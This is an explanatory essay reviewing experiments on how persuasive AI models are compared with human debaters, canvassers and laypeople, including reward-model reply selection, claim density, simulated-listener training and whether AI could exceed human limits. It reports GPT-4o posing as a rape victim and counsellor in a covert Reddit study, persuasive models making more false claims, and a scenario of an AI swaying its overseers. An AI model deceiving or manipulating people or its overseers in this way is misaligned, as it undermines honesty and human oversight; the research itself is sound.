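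Other results suggest that people differ little in how persuasive they are in this task. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of more than a thousand people and had far better incentives, but they beat random laypeople by only 2.5 percentage points. World-class debaters with eight hours of research beat the winners by only about one more point. If talent made a huge difference in a 14-minute typed chat, these comparisons should have shown it. The more serious doubt is whether a typed chat lets great persuaders use their full skill.

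### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments. The researchers instructed it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After a chat lasting a median of ten minutes, each participant decided how much of their £1 bonus to give.

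People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pp more of their £1 bonus than people who had a neutral chat, and people who had talked to the professional canvassers gave 6.6 pp more. The AI therefore raised about 21p extra per person and the canvassers about 7p. The gap of 14.7 pp, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, is the largest advantage for AI in any of the four experiments.

The AI's effect was about three times as large as the canvassers', but that ratio is much less certain than the gap. The interval for the canvassers' effect is wide, from 1.5 to 11.6 pp, partly because only 341 people had the neutral chat. Even if the AI's figure were exactly right, the ratio could be anywhere from about two to 14. Most of the AI's advantage came from persuading donors to give more. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 pp higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so the ratio does not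 mean that the AI found three times as many donors.

Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They gave it higher scores on all 14 questions about persuasive techniques, including how much it had stirred their emotions. The researchers point out that people may simply give high ratings on every question to whoever has convinced them.

The experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing professionals at their own job, but the job wasn't quite the same. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each of their own money, while the participants were deciding what to do with a pound the researchers had just given them.

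### What the experiments leave out

The participants were paid volunteers, so nobody had to win their attention first. The researchers acknowledge that it would be hard to get people to chat for 14 minutes outside a paid survey.

The persuaders were also strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead might not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts, such as doctors who message their patients. Much professional persuasion depends on such trust. For example, an official may meet with a lobbyist who has given them accurate information for ten years but turn away a stranger with a stronger argument.

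Every conversation was typed. The canvassers had the most practice at persuading people of anyone in the experiments, but they did slightly worse than the amateur tournament winners. Typing may have kept them from using their best skills, such as reading a face or choosing when to ask. The researchers cite evidence against this explanation, including findings that political video is only slightly more persuasive than text and that skilled listening adds nothing to a video conversation. Neither finding shows how a skilled negotiator would do against an AI in the same room, because negotiating takes much more than delivering a message or listening well.

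The chat software also made the task harder for the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-generated text, and people could not type while waiting for a reply, which meant they had to compose every message on the spot. Campaign workers who send political texts can prepare good answers in advance, so the AI's lead over them might be smaller.

The experiments included no experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators. The researchers had good reason to choose debaters, because factual argument had worked well on policy questions in earlier research. But debaters are trained to impress judges, which is a different skill from getting a reluctant person to agree. The persuaders also had no opponent in the conversation. Real decision-makers usually hear from the other side, as the Oversight Committee does in *AI 2027*, and a one-sided case is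 probably less persuasive once someone competent has answered it.

Outsiders can check only some of this work. The team has released the data behind its results and 24 example conversations, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't share the rest of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive AI. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which covers dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, limits its claim that AI can outperform human experts to "short text conversations".

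### Forethought's lower rating

Linch accepts these results but still rates current AI between the median human and the median professional, partly because he counts skills that the experiments didn't test, such as capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. He also compares AI with professionals doing their own jobs, such as salespeople making sales and diplomats negotiating. The experiments suggest that AI is at or above the professional level, but its effects in the world seem much smaller than that would imply. He trusts his overall impression of the world more, with what he calls moderate uncertainty.

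Some of Linch's evidence suggests that laboratory tests understate how persuasive AI can be. OpenAI asked contractors to compare GPT-4o's arguments with human ones from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on the forum, where they did better than about 98% of users. The AI posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Linch finds this lying more revealing than the percentile, because an AI trying to take over would lie too.

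The jump from the 78th to the 98th percentile is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments, whereas the Zurich researchers counted people who changed their minds. The false identities may also explain some of the difference. The comparison was with Reddit users, most of whom are presumably amateurs, so even the 98th percentile doesn't show how GPT-4o would compare with a professional.

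Linch's case for a lower rating therefore rests on the lack of visible real-world effects. Tadepalli argues more bluntly that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, we should be able to see it working. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, also thinks that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

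This is a good reason to doubt that AI has much influence today, but a weaker reason to doubt its skill at persuasion. A persuader's total influence depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves each one. If an AI moves each person by 13 points and canvassers move each person by 7, but the canvassers reach ten times as many people, the AI will have less than a fifth of their total effect. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the canvassers were more persuasive.

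Linch can reply that getting people to listen is part of the skill. A salesperson whose customers hang up after ten seconds is bad at selling, however good the rest of the pitch. That is fair under his broad definition, and paid experiments can't test this ability. But AI also has limited reach for reasons unrelated to skill. In 2024, for example, Anthropic banned customers from using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that many platforms require users to prove who they are. If nobody has used an AI to lobby a senator, its lack of success doesn't show whether it would be good at lobbying.

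Linch's rating is therefore reasonable as an average over many skills, but it hides how uneven the evidence is. For typed argument with a stranger, the experiments support a rating well above the median professional. Fundraisers were the only professionals tested on something like their own work, and AI beat them by a wide margin too. For long relationships, negotiation and founding a movement, there is too little evidence to place AI in any tier. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), Linch still puts AI well within the human range, though he thinks it is reasonably likely to go significantly beyond the best humans soon.

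Linch rates today's AI just below the typical lobbyist, who is a median professional. The experiments suggest that it already has one of a lobbyist's skills, making a good case quickly. They don't show whether it could also do the slower work of building relationships with officials.

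## What makes AI conversations persuasive

The AI that beat the debaters was instructed to persuade by supplying information. The instruction came from a larger study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, varying the persuader's size, training and instructions. They used 19 language models and 707 statements on political issues. Participants followed much the same procedure as in the later contests with experts, and their chats lasted nine minutes on average. An AI with web search then checked the 466,769 factual claims that the models had made.

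The table shows the starting effect for each change and how much the change added to it. The starting effects come from the manuscript Hackenburg and colleagues prepared for the journal.

| Change | Added effect (pp) | Effect without it (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
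| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Giving the model personal data about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

These gains can't simply be added together, because the researchers measured them on different models and the changes partly work in the same way. To estimate the effect of the best combinations, they used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved people's views by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2 pp.

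### Conversation against a single message

Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 percentage points (41%) further than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.6 points (52%).

However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their studies were smaller and could easily have missed a difference of 3 percentage points, as in the hypothetical congestion-charge experiment.

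Part of the effect lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In the much later follow-up to the contests with experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

### Do bigger models persuade better?

AI developers usually measure a model's scale by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) or by compute (the number of calculations used to train it). Many abilities improve by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by ten, so researchers plot them against the logarithm of compute, where going from 1 unit to 10 covers the same distance as going from 10 to 100.

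In the *Science* experiments, persuasion followed a straight line on this plot. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 pp, with an interval from 1.07 to 2.13. If C is a future model's compute and C₀ is that of the leading models of early 2025, the predicted effect is

effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C / C₀).

A model with 100 times the compute would therefore shift people's views by about 13.8 percentage points. Because persuasion rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the returns diminish. Doubling the compute adds only about half a point, and each extra point requires about 4.3 times as much compute.

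The trend was clearest among open models, whose weights anyone can download, with a slope of 1.83 pp. The researchers gave all of these models the same training in conversation, so they differed mainly in scale. Among commercial models the slope was only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which includes both zero and the open models' slope. The interval is wide partly because companies train their models in different and secret ways.

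Among commercial models, scale can matter less than other factors. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1 pp), although outside estimates put their compute at roughly five and twelve times GPT-4o's. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 pp. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text. One round of OpenAI's post-training therefore raised persuasion by more than the predicted gain from 100 times the compute.

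For single messages, making models larger may eventually stop making them more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, used 24 models to write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. It had 25,982 participants, and those in the treatment groups read one message each. A model of average size moved readers 5.8 pp. Every 2.7-fold increase in parameters added 1.26 pp, or 2.9 pp for a tenfold increase.

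That looks steeper than the slope for conversations, but the smallest model had only 70 million parameters and could hardly write. Much of the gain came from models learning to write coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this basic competence, size was no longer a statistically significant predictor of persuasion. The strongest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, had perfect competence scores but were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

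The curve that best fitted these data flattens out near the top, implying that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 percentage point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. But the team chose this curve after seeing the data, and another that fitted only somewhat worse implies a gain of perhaps 5 points.

Conversation probably gives a larger model more room to use its abilities. A 200-word message can hold only a few facts and can't respond to an objection, whereas a chat gives the model several chances to add facts and answer objections. This may be why the trend for conversations stayed straight across four orders of magnitude of compute and a more flexible curve did not predict the results any better.

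So far, newer models do not appear much more persuasive than older ones. In the 2026 contests with experts, systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved people by about 13 percentage points on average, not far above the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the 2026 models all had the most effective instruction and debaters had picked the issues, while the earlier figure also averages over weaker instructions. These differences would mostly inflate the newer models' advantage, so there is no sign of a large improvement.

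### Training a model to persuade

The *Science* team first tried to make the open models more persuasive by training them to imitate 9,270 of the most successful earlier conversations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Some of those conversations may have succeeded because the listener was easy to convince, in which case copying the AI's half would teach the model little.

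Reward modelling worked much better. It has four steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade somebody, with the person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. This copy is the reward model, and it never talks to anyone.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies to each message, or 20 in the third experiment.
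4. The reward model scored the replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

This method doesn't train the persuading model. The software picks the reply that the reward model scores highest, so the gain depends on how much the replies vary. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model scores them perfectly, the best of 12 replies will be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average one, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The method added 2.3 pp for open models but only 0.6 pp for commercial ones. The team suggests this is because the commercial models' replies are more consistent.

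Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, gained the most. Its effect rose from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that people with little money could use this method to avoid the safeguards that companies build into their own models. They also think the method could work better than it did, because their reward model could choose only between replies written under the same instruction and so could not switch strategies.

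The method needs a lot of human data. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations took more than 8,000 hours of people's time. A popular chatbot has far more conversations than that every day, but its makers don't normally ask users for their opinions before and after each one. A company that did, or that could infer changes of opinion from what users wrote, would have a much larger training set than any academic team.

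### Facts work better than personal data

In each conversation, the software gave the model one of eight instructions. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 percentage points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, or 27% more. No other instruction added more than 1.4 points.

Deep canvassing and moral reframing, two methods that political scientists regard well, did worse than the simplest instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out and listens to the other person's views before arguing. Moral reframing ties a policy to the listener's own values. An AI may be bad at these methods, or nine minutes of typing may be too short for them, so the result doesn't show that they fail when people use them face to face.

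Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive, by 0.43 pp on average and by no more than 1 pp in any version tested. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine further details such as age, party and trust in AI. They put this information in the model's instructions, used it in fine-tuning and built it into the reward model.

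*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader and untailored ones. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage from tailoring. Salvi and colleagues reported that personal data had helped GPT-4 in debates, but this claim no longer held after their correction. These results are consistent with the small benefit found in the *Science* experiments, which were large enough to detect an effect that smaller studies would have missed.

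None of these experiments gave an AI the kind of knowledge that Agent-5 has in *AI 2027*. Knowing that someone is 45 and votes Conservative is very different from having read their emails for a year. Detailed knowledge of one person's fears, debts and rivalries might help a persuader much more, but nobody has tested this in an experiment of similar size.

### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. Overall, the AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate (above 50 on a 100-point scale). Its scores agreed fairly closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (correlation 0.84).

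When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies with a reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

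The 500 most persuasive conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims in each of the most persuasive conversations, on average, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The falsehoods may be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason these conversations were persuasive. A model that must produce 25 facts in a few minutes will probably run out of ones it can recall accurately. Across all the experiments, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one large open model to make information up did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5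 percentage points.

If that is right, a better-informed model could be just as persuasive while saying fewer false things. Some evidence supports this. Imitation training made the open models about 5 pp more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. But a developer who trains a model only to persuade has no reason to correct its mistakes, since false claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones.

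### Holding AI to human speed

In the contests with experts, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The AI may have won because it made more arguments than a world champion, even if they were no better.

The researchers therefore added a handicapped AI to the second experiment, alongside the coached debaters and the normal AI. Software delayed its replies by 92 seconds on average. Keeping the replies short was harder, because models often ignored instructions about length. The team solved this by setting a new target each day:

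next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length the researchers wanted, p is the share of conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, so that shorter replies later make up for the earlier long ones. The handicapped AI ended up averaging 55 words.

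The handicap removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The normal AI beat the handicapped version by 4.2 pp. The handicap did not shorten conversations, which lasted about six and a half exchanges with either version.

Because participants were randomly assigned to the AIs, this is good evidence that length and speed caused most of the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. The restricted AI may still have been more skilled than the debaters in some ways, but it had no visible edge in choosing or wording arguments.

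People speak several times faster than the debaters typed, and nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. So an AI that talks to officials through a video avatar, as Agent-5 does, would lose much of the advantage measured in the experiments, unless it could compensate in some other way, such as with better recall of facts. Nobody has yet run a spoken version of the experiments.

### Why more claims might persuade

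The researchers' explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The normal AI made about 37 and the handicapped AI about 12. People who talked to the handicapped AI also gave lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat were lower by only half as much.

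Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the size of the persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI. The *Science* experiments had already linked claim density to persuasion: each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points.

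Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the pattern, but their data can't distinguish between them. One is that each claim persuades the listener a little more, so the effect should grow steadily with the number of claims. But at 0.3 pp per claim, leaving out 25 claims should have reduced the handicapped AI's effect by 7.5 pp, and it fell by only 4.2 pp.

Or perhaps most claims have no effect, and making more of them raises the chance of including one that matters to the listener. If each claim had a 5% chance of working, 12 claims would have a 46% chance of including one that worked, and 37 claims would have an 85% chance. This would fit the diminishing returns. It would also mean that an AI that knew its listener well enough could choose the right claim and leave out the rest.

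The last possibility is that people treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. Opinions formed with so little thought usually fade quickly, yet the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did (14% against 5%). However, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75), which suggests that people gave credit for false claims too.

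Claim density may not be the cause at all. The R² of 0.89 describes 13 group averages, and groups that made more claims differed in other ways too. The AI that made the most claims also wrote the most and answered fastest. The researchers acknowledge that its long, rapid replies may have worked by leaving people little time to think of objections. They found that claims predicted persuasion better than word counts did, but the two rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

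Two results fit the claim-density account poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made four to five afterwards. The handicapped AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Reward modelling added 2.3 pp to the open models' effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 pp per claim would explain about a seventh of the gain. The reward model seems to have chosen better replies as well as ones with more claims.

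An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning an AI to make, say, 10 or 30 claims in replies of the same length and speed. Until then, the safest conclusion is that AI's ability to write a lot very quickly gives it an advantage in text, probably in large part because it can supply many facts.

### From opinions to actions

The findings so far concern what people say they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation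 behind the petition.

In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive chat were 12.8 percentage points (pp) more likely to sign than people who had a neutral one, and they gave the organisation an extra 4.9 pp of a cash bonus, or about 8 pence. In the second experiment, the difference in signing was 19.7 pp. Claude Opus 4.6 later increased giving to Save the Children by much more, 21.3 pp, so the effect on giving depends heavily on the charity, the model, the instructions or all of these.

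Telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points (pp). Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 pp, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6 pp. Letting the AI combine all the strategies worked best, at 23.7 pp. People who said they had learned more also changed their opinions more, but they were no more likely to sign.

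Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With only eight strategies, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible. The facts instruction's poor result is stronger evidence, because the team had preregistered that comparison for the second experiment.

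Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Political scientists similarly distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Winning a vote from an official who already half agrees is more like collecting signatures than changing opinions, so the number of facts an AI can present may matter little.

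## Whether AI persuasion could pass any human ceiling

What Agent-5 does goes far beyond winning typed arguments by a few percentage points. By making Agent-5 a superintelligence, *AI 2027* assumes that AI can become much more persuasive than the best human. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, makes the same assumption when it predicts that within our lifetimes AI will persuade far better than people do. The case for this assumption rests on how human talent is distributed, on combining many people's skills in one system, and on training.

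### The bell curve

In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats persuasion as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others from the same number of social encounters. He places Bill Clinton about six standard deviations above average in charisma, as the sprinter Usain Bolt is in running. He argues that if nature set a limit close to what humans can do, talented people would bunch up just below it. If nobody could run faster than 15 mph, for instance, many athletes would run at about 15 mph and none would stand out. Clinton does stand out, so Alexander concludes that Clinton's charisma reflects the size of the human population, and that it would be a crazy coincidence if the natural limit were exactly at his level.

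The argument's premises are easier to dispute than its arithmetic, which is correct. On average, the best of 8 billion draws from a normal distribution lies about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and doubling the population would add only 0.1.

Clinton's career may be a poor measure of his skill, because he also had the right party, opponent and economy. Politicians seldom get to repeat their rise in a different country or decade, so it is hard to separate talent from timing. The argument also doesn't establish how far away the limit is. A reader pointed out in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that chess ratings stop climbing once there is nothing more to learn about the game, and that programs now play close to perfectly. But those programs passed the best humans by hundreds of rating points before they reached that level.

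A deeper problem with the comparison to running is that an argument's effect, unlike Bolt's speed, depends partly on someone else. Listeners don't become easier to persuade because the persuader has improved. A limit on persuasion could therefore come from the audience, in which case the distribution of talent among persuaders would be little help in estimating it.

### How much human persuaders actually differ

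From the contests between AI and experts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuasiveness within a group of people had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points (pp). If persuasiveness is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 people would be about 3.2 standard deviations, or 2.3 pp, above their group's average, and the best of 8 billion would be 4.5 pp above it. Random laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 pp, so the most persuasive layperson on Earth would move them by about 9.2 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI.

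The estimated standard deviation of 0.7 pp is uncertain, and the amateur tournament suggests it may be too low. The winners were roughly the top tenth of the field, and the top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. They should therefore have beaten random laypeople by 1.2 pp, but they beat them by 2.5 pp. Better pay and several hours of practice may explain the difference. If talent explains the whole 2.5 pp lead, the standard deviation is about 1.4 pp, or more if the tournament sometimes picked the wrong people.

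| Group | Group average (pp) | Best of 1,000 if the spread is 0.7 pp | Best of 1,000 if the spread is 1.4 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 12.0 | 14.2 |

With the wider spread, the best of 1,000 coached world-class debaters would narrowly beat the AI, though there are probably fewer than 1,000 such debaters.

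The AI's 4.0 pp lead over the best individual estimate, 9.9 pp for a coached debater, is probably overstated, because the researchers had pulled that estimate towards the group's average. If coached debaters really differ by 0.7 pp, the best of the 43 would probably be at about 11.2 pp. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. The researchers note that chance would produce about 16 such results, but that figure assumes every human is exactly as good as the AI. Most were clearly worse, so chance should produce far fewer, and it remains possible that a handful of people could match the AI.

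Both sides can cite these results. A sceptic could argue that talent counts for little in this task. Alexander expects people to bunch near a natural limit, and the elite debaters seem to have done so. The researchers could detect no differences in skill among them, coaching produced no clear gain, and an AI held to their speed and message length did exactly as well as they did. This is consistent with a ceiling of around 10 percentage points for short, slow, typed messages, but noise in the individual results could have hidden real differences in skill.

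For someone who expects growth, the important fact is that the AI got past this apparent ceiling by writing more. No human can write 294 words in under a second, so Alexander's conclusion holds for typed chat, because the best human is well short of what is possible. But the AI didn't get there by being further out on the bell curve of human ability, much as a car beats Bolt without being a better runner. The result doesn't support the idea of an AI with Clinton's gift multiplied, since nothing in the experiments looks like such a gift.

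### Combining the skills of many persuaders

Alexander's other argument does not require an AI to exceed the human maximum in any single skill. The most persuasive people are good at different things. His examples include Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft, Steve Jobs's inspirational and slightly cultish style, and Taylor Swift's hold on her fans. A superintelligence could at least combine these skills and use whichever style works on each person.

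Suppose listeners come in three equally common kinds, and each kind moves 12 points in response to a different style of persuasion and 3 points in response to the other two. A persuader with a single style averages (12 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 6 points. A system that can use all three styles and always picks the right one averages 12, twice the human result, without doing anything a human couldn't do. If it picks correctly only half the time, it averages 7.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from reading the listener correctly.

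There is little evidence that anyone can do this. Personal data barely helped the models in the *Science* experiments. In the contests with experts, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The argument could still be right, since all three styles in the example above also have the same average. But any differences between listeners have yet to be measured.

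Current models may not be working out what their listeners know or want at all. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about three policy proposals. The persuader knew everything about the proposals, while the listener lacked four of the nine relevant facts. Learning two particular facts of those four would lead the listener to choose the persuader's favourite, but learning all four would lead it to choose something else. The persuader therefore had to work out what the listener knew and wanted, then choose which facts to reveal.

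OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did very well at persuading a bot that responded only to relevant facts when it could see the bot's knowledge and preferences. When it had to find them out by asking, it did no better than chance. Humans did moderately well in both versions. Yet o3 out-persuaded humans when the listeners were real people, although the difference was statistically significant only when it could see their views. It apparently succeeded through general rhetoric. A believer in the combination argument can say that much persuasive power is still untapped, because o3 won without using the skill that matching requires. A sceptic can reply that understanding the listener may not add much if a persuader does this well without it. The experiment doesn't show which of them is right, and newer models may be better at asking.

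There is also a practical limit on how far an AI can vary what it says from person to person, because this works only as long as people don't compare their conversations. Private conversations still give it an advantage over a human politician, who must give one speech to everybody. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the members of the Oversight Committee can read each other's conversations with the AI, which would expose many of the differences.

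### Training against human listeners

If persuasion is trainable, more feedback and more attempts should keep improving it. This is how machines surpassed humans at chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each clear win or loss. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told EFF, a digital rights organisation, that people who expect superintelligence very soon tend to think most real-world tasks are like chess in this way, and that he disagrees.

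Persuasion differs because the signal comes from a person, and it is both slow and noisy. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model is 1 pp more persuasive than the old one, and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the developer needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300

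conversations with each version. At nine minutes each, the two versions together take about 1,900 hours of people's time. For lasting persuasion it is much worse. The AI in the contests with experts kept about 14% of its effect after five to ten months, so a 1 pp advantage would shrink to 0.14 pp, and detecting that takes about 50 times as many conversations, or 320,000 per version. The developer would also have to wait months for the answer.

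A popular chatbot has enough conversations to average out the noise, if its makers measured users' opinions, so noise doesn't rule out steady improvement at short, common kinds of conversation. Noise is a much bigger obstacle for rare kinds. A president decides only once whether to accept China's offer of a treaty, so an AI would not have 6,300 similar cases to practise on.

Feedback on a whole conversation is also hard to learn from, because it doesn't show which message worked. One way around this is to train on simulated listeners. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a listener with a hidden personality and written rules for resisting, and a smaller model learned to persuade that listener. Under one rule, for example, a tactic repeated more than twice without progress would permanently stop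 working.

After each message, software made a copy of the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the listener in the copy, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. The software then read off the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The average of the three is a belief score B between −1 and 1, and the persuader's reward for message t is

r = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

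If the score rises from −0.2 to 0.3, the reward is 0.25. These rewards add up to half the total change in belief, so the persuader can't earn more by dragging the conversation out. It also receives a reward for the listener's final decision.

The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best version trained only on conversation outcomes reached 35.8%, and the best untrained model, among a group that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. Better feedback clearly helps a lot. An earlier experiment, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), also made a small model more persuasive by training it against a simulated listener, though it remained less persuasive than the leading models.

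But these results come from persuading software. Nobody can copy a real person in the middle of a conversation and read off the probability that they agree, and a model that trains on a simulation may learn only how to persuade the simulation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs after every message and compared them with simulated ones. An AI judge scored the conversations for how human the listener seemed. Real people scored 80 out of 100, and ordinary simulated listeners scored about 65. A simulated listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, updated after each argument, scored 81.

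Persuaders' scores depended on which listener they faced. A naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated listener about 8 points towards its side but moved the listener with the belief network about 7 points away. The ranking of leading models also changed with the listener. A developer who trained against the ordinary simulation would therefore have rewarded a persuader that might put real people off.

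*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. A persuader earned similar scores with real participants and with simulated listeners built from their profiles. However, an AI judge assigned the scores from the conversations, so they don't show that the real and simulated listeners changed their minds to the same degree. Simulated listeners will probably improve as experiments on real people supply more data for building them. For now, they seem good enough to teach a model general competence at persuasion, but too unreliable to take it far beyond the methods people have already shown to work on each other.

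An AI could avoid most of this if it learned social skills from very few examples, as Alexander thinks the most charismatic humans do. The scenario gives Agent-4 and Agent-5 enormous gains in learning efficiency, but the dispute is over whether those gains would extend to reading people, and no experiment on today's models settles it.

### Is persuasion a low-ceiling skill?

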